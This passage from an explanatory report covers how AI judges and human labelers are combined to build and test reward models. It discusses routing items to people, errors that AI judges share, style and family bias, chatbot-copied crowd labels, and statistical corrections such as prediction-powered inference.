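This result is compatible with the success of synthetic data in the budget experiment, where the models started with no chat training and could learn a lot from any decent examples. The Skywork reward model had already been trained on a good set of comparisons, so the AI labels may have added little. The language models of 2025 may also have been weaker judges than those available now.

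### Which items should still go to people?

In routing, a developer sends some items to people and the rest to a machine. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024), from the research institute Ai2, describes software that learns which items are worth a human label. The researchers collected both human and GPT-4 labels for more than 10,000 comparisons and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They fitted a formula that predicts a reward model's test score from the kinds of items people labeled. The best mixture used human labels for about 37% of the items and outperformed human labels alone.

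If a human label costs 70 cents and a machine label costs 0.1 cents, that mixture cuts the cost of 10,000 labels from $7,000 to about $2,600. The saving begins only with the next dataset, because the software must first be trained on items that people have labeled.

Human labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple requests don't need a human label and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for the AI. If so, crowdworkers may add nothing on the expert tasks that are hardest for the AI.

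The software chose its mixtures to do well on a test called RewardBench. Liu and colleagues found that reward models whose RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90 did not reliably improve on other tests. The 37% figure may therefore not apply to other goals.

Routing by a model's confidence is simpler, and it worked for Google DeepMind's fact-checkers. But people who review only the less certain verdicts miss confident mistakes, which AI labels can make more common. Hakimi and colleagues found that when their comment-sorting models had trained on human labels, 2% to 14% of the models' errors came with over 90% confidence. The range was 11% to 30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21% to 39% with labels from the open model Qwen3.5. In the same study, requesting labels for the comments a model was least sure about was no more reliable than choosing comments at random.

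*The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system that routes online shopping data to a quick AI answer, a slower reasoning model or a person. The system uses each human verdict to improve, and it assesses whether extra reasoning is worth the cost for a given item instead of assuming that hard items always need it.

### Mistakes that AI judges share

AI judges can be very accurate when people write clear criteria for them. *Continual Learning Exam* (Zhao, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI judges on 732 criteria for professional tasks. The cheapest, which used DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched the human verdict on 96.9% of them. On another set of 556 criteria, it was run three times and gave the same verdict each time on 553. Running it again would therefore probably correct few of its mistakes.

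Using judges from different companies should help if they make different mistakes. The published agreement rates make it possible to check. When verdicts are either pass or fail, two judges that are both wrong must agree with each other, so

shared errors = (errors of A + errors of B − disagreements between A and B) / 2

The DeepSeek judge made 23 errors when measured against the human verdicts, the Claude Opus 5 judge made 20, and the GPT-5.6-Sol judge made 33. The DeepSeek and Claude judges disagreed with each other on 25 criteria, so they shared (23 + 20 − 25) / 2 = 9 errors. Claude and GPT also shared nine, and DeepSeek and GPT shared two. Each pair would share about one error if the judges' errors were independent.

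A majority vote of all three would be wrong on 16 to 20 criteria, which is little or no better than Claude's judge alone. If their errors were independent, the vote would be wrong on two or three. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the human verdicts, but a developer that relied on the vote would not find out which.

In the TikTok study, Hakimi and colleagues tested two setups each of GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5. All four flagged comments about border control as hostile more often than people did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. The models seem to have reacted to border-related words used in a negative tone, whatever the writer's position. Too few comments were about border control to affect overall accuracy much, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

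Other errors nearly disappeared when the researchers split the question in two. When asked only whether a comment was hostile to immigrants, GPT-5.2 flagged comments about welfare and economic competition 29 points more often than people did. The gap fell to less than one point when the model was asked separately whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively.

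Neither study reports how accurate a judge is on work by a closely related model. In *Continual Learning Exam*, the DeepSeek judge graded another DeepSeek model, but the published agreement rates don't show that case separately. The judge might miss more mistakes there, since two models trained on much the same text may misread a statute in the same way.

### Style and family resemblance

A judge biased toward a particular style will favor models that write in it, possibly including models related to it. Liu and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, a test in which style sometimes favors the right answer and sometimes the wrong one. A leading 70-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 92% of the time when style favored the right answer and 54% when it favored the wrong one. Their own eight-billion-parameter model, trained on the filtered comparisons, scored 97% and 87%. Better data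 can therefore remove much of this bias.

A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to isolate, because a model may also win on merit. In DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues' test of research reports, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, but the Gemini model it tested came only seventh of 16 systems. The judge checked whether each report contained specific facts, which leaves little room for taste. However, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had chosen those facts and written the criteria, for about $11 per report topic. Claude Opus 5 came first, six points ahead of the next system. It may have written the best reports, or it may tend to include the same facts that Opus 4.8 would choose.

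A developer could estimate how much an AI judge favors its own model family by having people score the same answers. If the judge scores its own family's answers five points higher than people do, and other models' answers only one point higher, the four-point difference looks like favoritism.

### When the human label comes from a chatbot

Some labels sold as human are copied from a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms and checked for signs that participants had used a language model. It flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants also came from closely related internet addresses, which suggests some were working together or were the same person.

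The sample was so small that the true rate on Prolific could be anywhere from about 2% to 19%. These were also survey answers, and nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for experts working through vendors. Experts have more to lose if a vendor catches them, but their tasks are longer, so a chatbot saves them more time.

Researchers try to keep labelers from using AI in several ways. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, told labelers not to use it, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text of a post. The paper acknowledges that no procedure can rule out AI use. Someone can still photograph the screen or retype a short post.

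Using AI doesn't always lower quality. The Skywork labelers did best when they used AI tools but had to make the final decision themselves. Undisclosed use does more damage because the developer is paying for what it thinks is an independent human check. Suppose an AI judge is wrong on 10% of items, honest labelers are always right, and the others copy their answers from the same model. If 8% of the labels are copied, the judge appears to be wrong on 9.2% of items. If 84% are copied, it appears to be wrong on only 1.6%.

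### Correcting a large machine-labeled set

Biased labels distort any statistic calculated from them, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the bias. In the TikTok study, the four AI setups labeled nearly the same 26,000 comments, but the number they flagged as hostile ranged from 5,651 (22%) to 8,315 (32%), depending on the model and settings. The usual margin of error for a sample this large is about half a percentage point, which would make either percentage look precise.

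A small human sample can correct such an estimate. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. An AI judge labels everything, people label a random sample, and the average difference between the two on that sample is subtracted from the AI's result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula:

corrected share = AI's share − average of (AI label − human label)

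Suppose an AI judge marks 80% of 10,000 legal answers as correct. Lawyers then check a random 200 of them. They reject 30 answers that the judge accepted and accept six that it rejected. In this sample, the judge overstates the share correct by (30 − 6) / 200, or 12 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 68%.

The uncertainty has two parts. If p is the AI's share, n the number of items it labeled, d the rate at which it disagrees with the lawyers, b its average bias and m the number of items the lawyers checked, the variance is

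p(1 − p)/n + (d − b²)/m

Here d is 36/200, or 0.18, and b is 0.12. The 95% margin of error is 5.7 points, compared with 6.5 points using the lawyers' 200 verdicts alone. The AI labels reduce the margin of error by about as much as 58 more verdicts from lawyers would. Those verdicts would cost $5,800 at $100 each, while the AI labels would cost $2,700 at 27 cents each.

A more accurate judge would save the lawyers much more work. If it disagreed with them on only 6% of answers and overstated the score by three points, the margin of error would fall to about 3.5 points. Lawyers working alone would have to check about 690 answers to match that. But if the judge disagreed with them on a quarter of the answers and its errors canceled out on average, using it would make the estimate less precise than the lawyers' verdicts alone.

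*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method to search engines, where people label individual documents but the score measures a whole list of results. In each case the human sample has to represent the full set. A developer that routes only the answers its AI judge is unsure about to lawyers can't treat their verdicts as a random sample, so it needs to set aside part of the budget for labeling a random sample too.

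The correction also applies only to the average. It shows that the judge is 12 points too generous but not which of the other 9,800 answers are mislabeled, so it is much more useful for testing a model than for cleaning up its training data.

### If the human labels are wrong too

Suppose the lawyers in the legal example were in a hurry and accepted every correct answer, but also a fifth of the incorrect ones. If 60% of the answers are correct, the lawyers accept 60% + 0.2 × 40%, or 68%. Checking more answers would bring the corrected estimate closer to 68%, not to the true 60%. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, comparing an AI judge's labels with people's measures whether the judge agrees with them, not whether it is right.

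Human reference labels contain errors. Hakimi and colleagues asked an expert to relabel 120 of their test comments without seeing the crowd's labels, and the expert disagreed with the crowd's majority on 12% of them. Among comments where the crowd had been unanimous, the expert disagreed on about 4%.

A developer that knows how often its lawyers err can correct for that as well. If they accept a share s of the correct answers and a share a of the incorrect ones, then

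true share = (share accepted − a) / (s − a)

With the numbers above, that gives (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or 60%.

Estimating the AI judge's error rates this way also assumes that the judge and the lawyers make mistakes independently. This assumption fails if the same confidently stated citation misleads both, or if the lawyers have seen the judge's verdict and rely on it too much.

Someone also has to measure the lawyers' error rate. The developer could give them 50 answers, each with a planted fault, at a cost of $5,000. If the lawyers accepted ten, the estimate of a would be 20%, plus or minus about 11 points. The true share of correct answers could then be between about 54% and 65%, before counting the uncertainty in the 68%.
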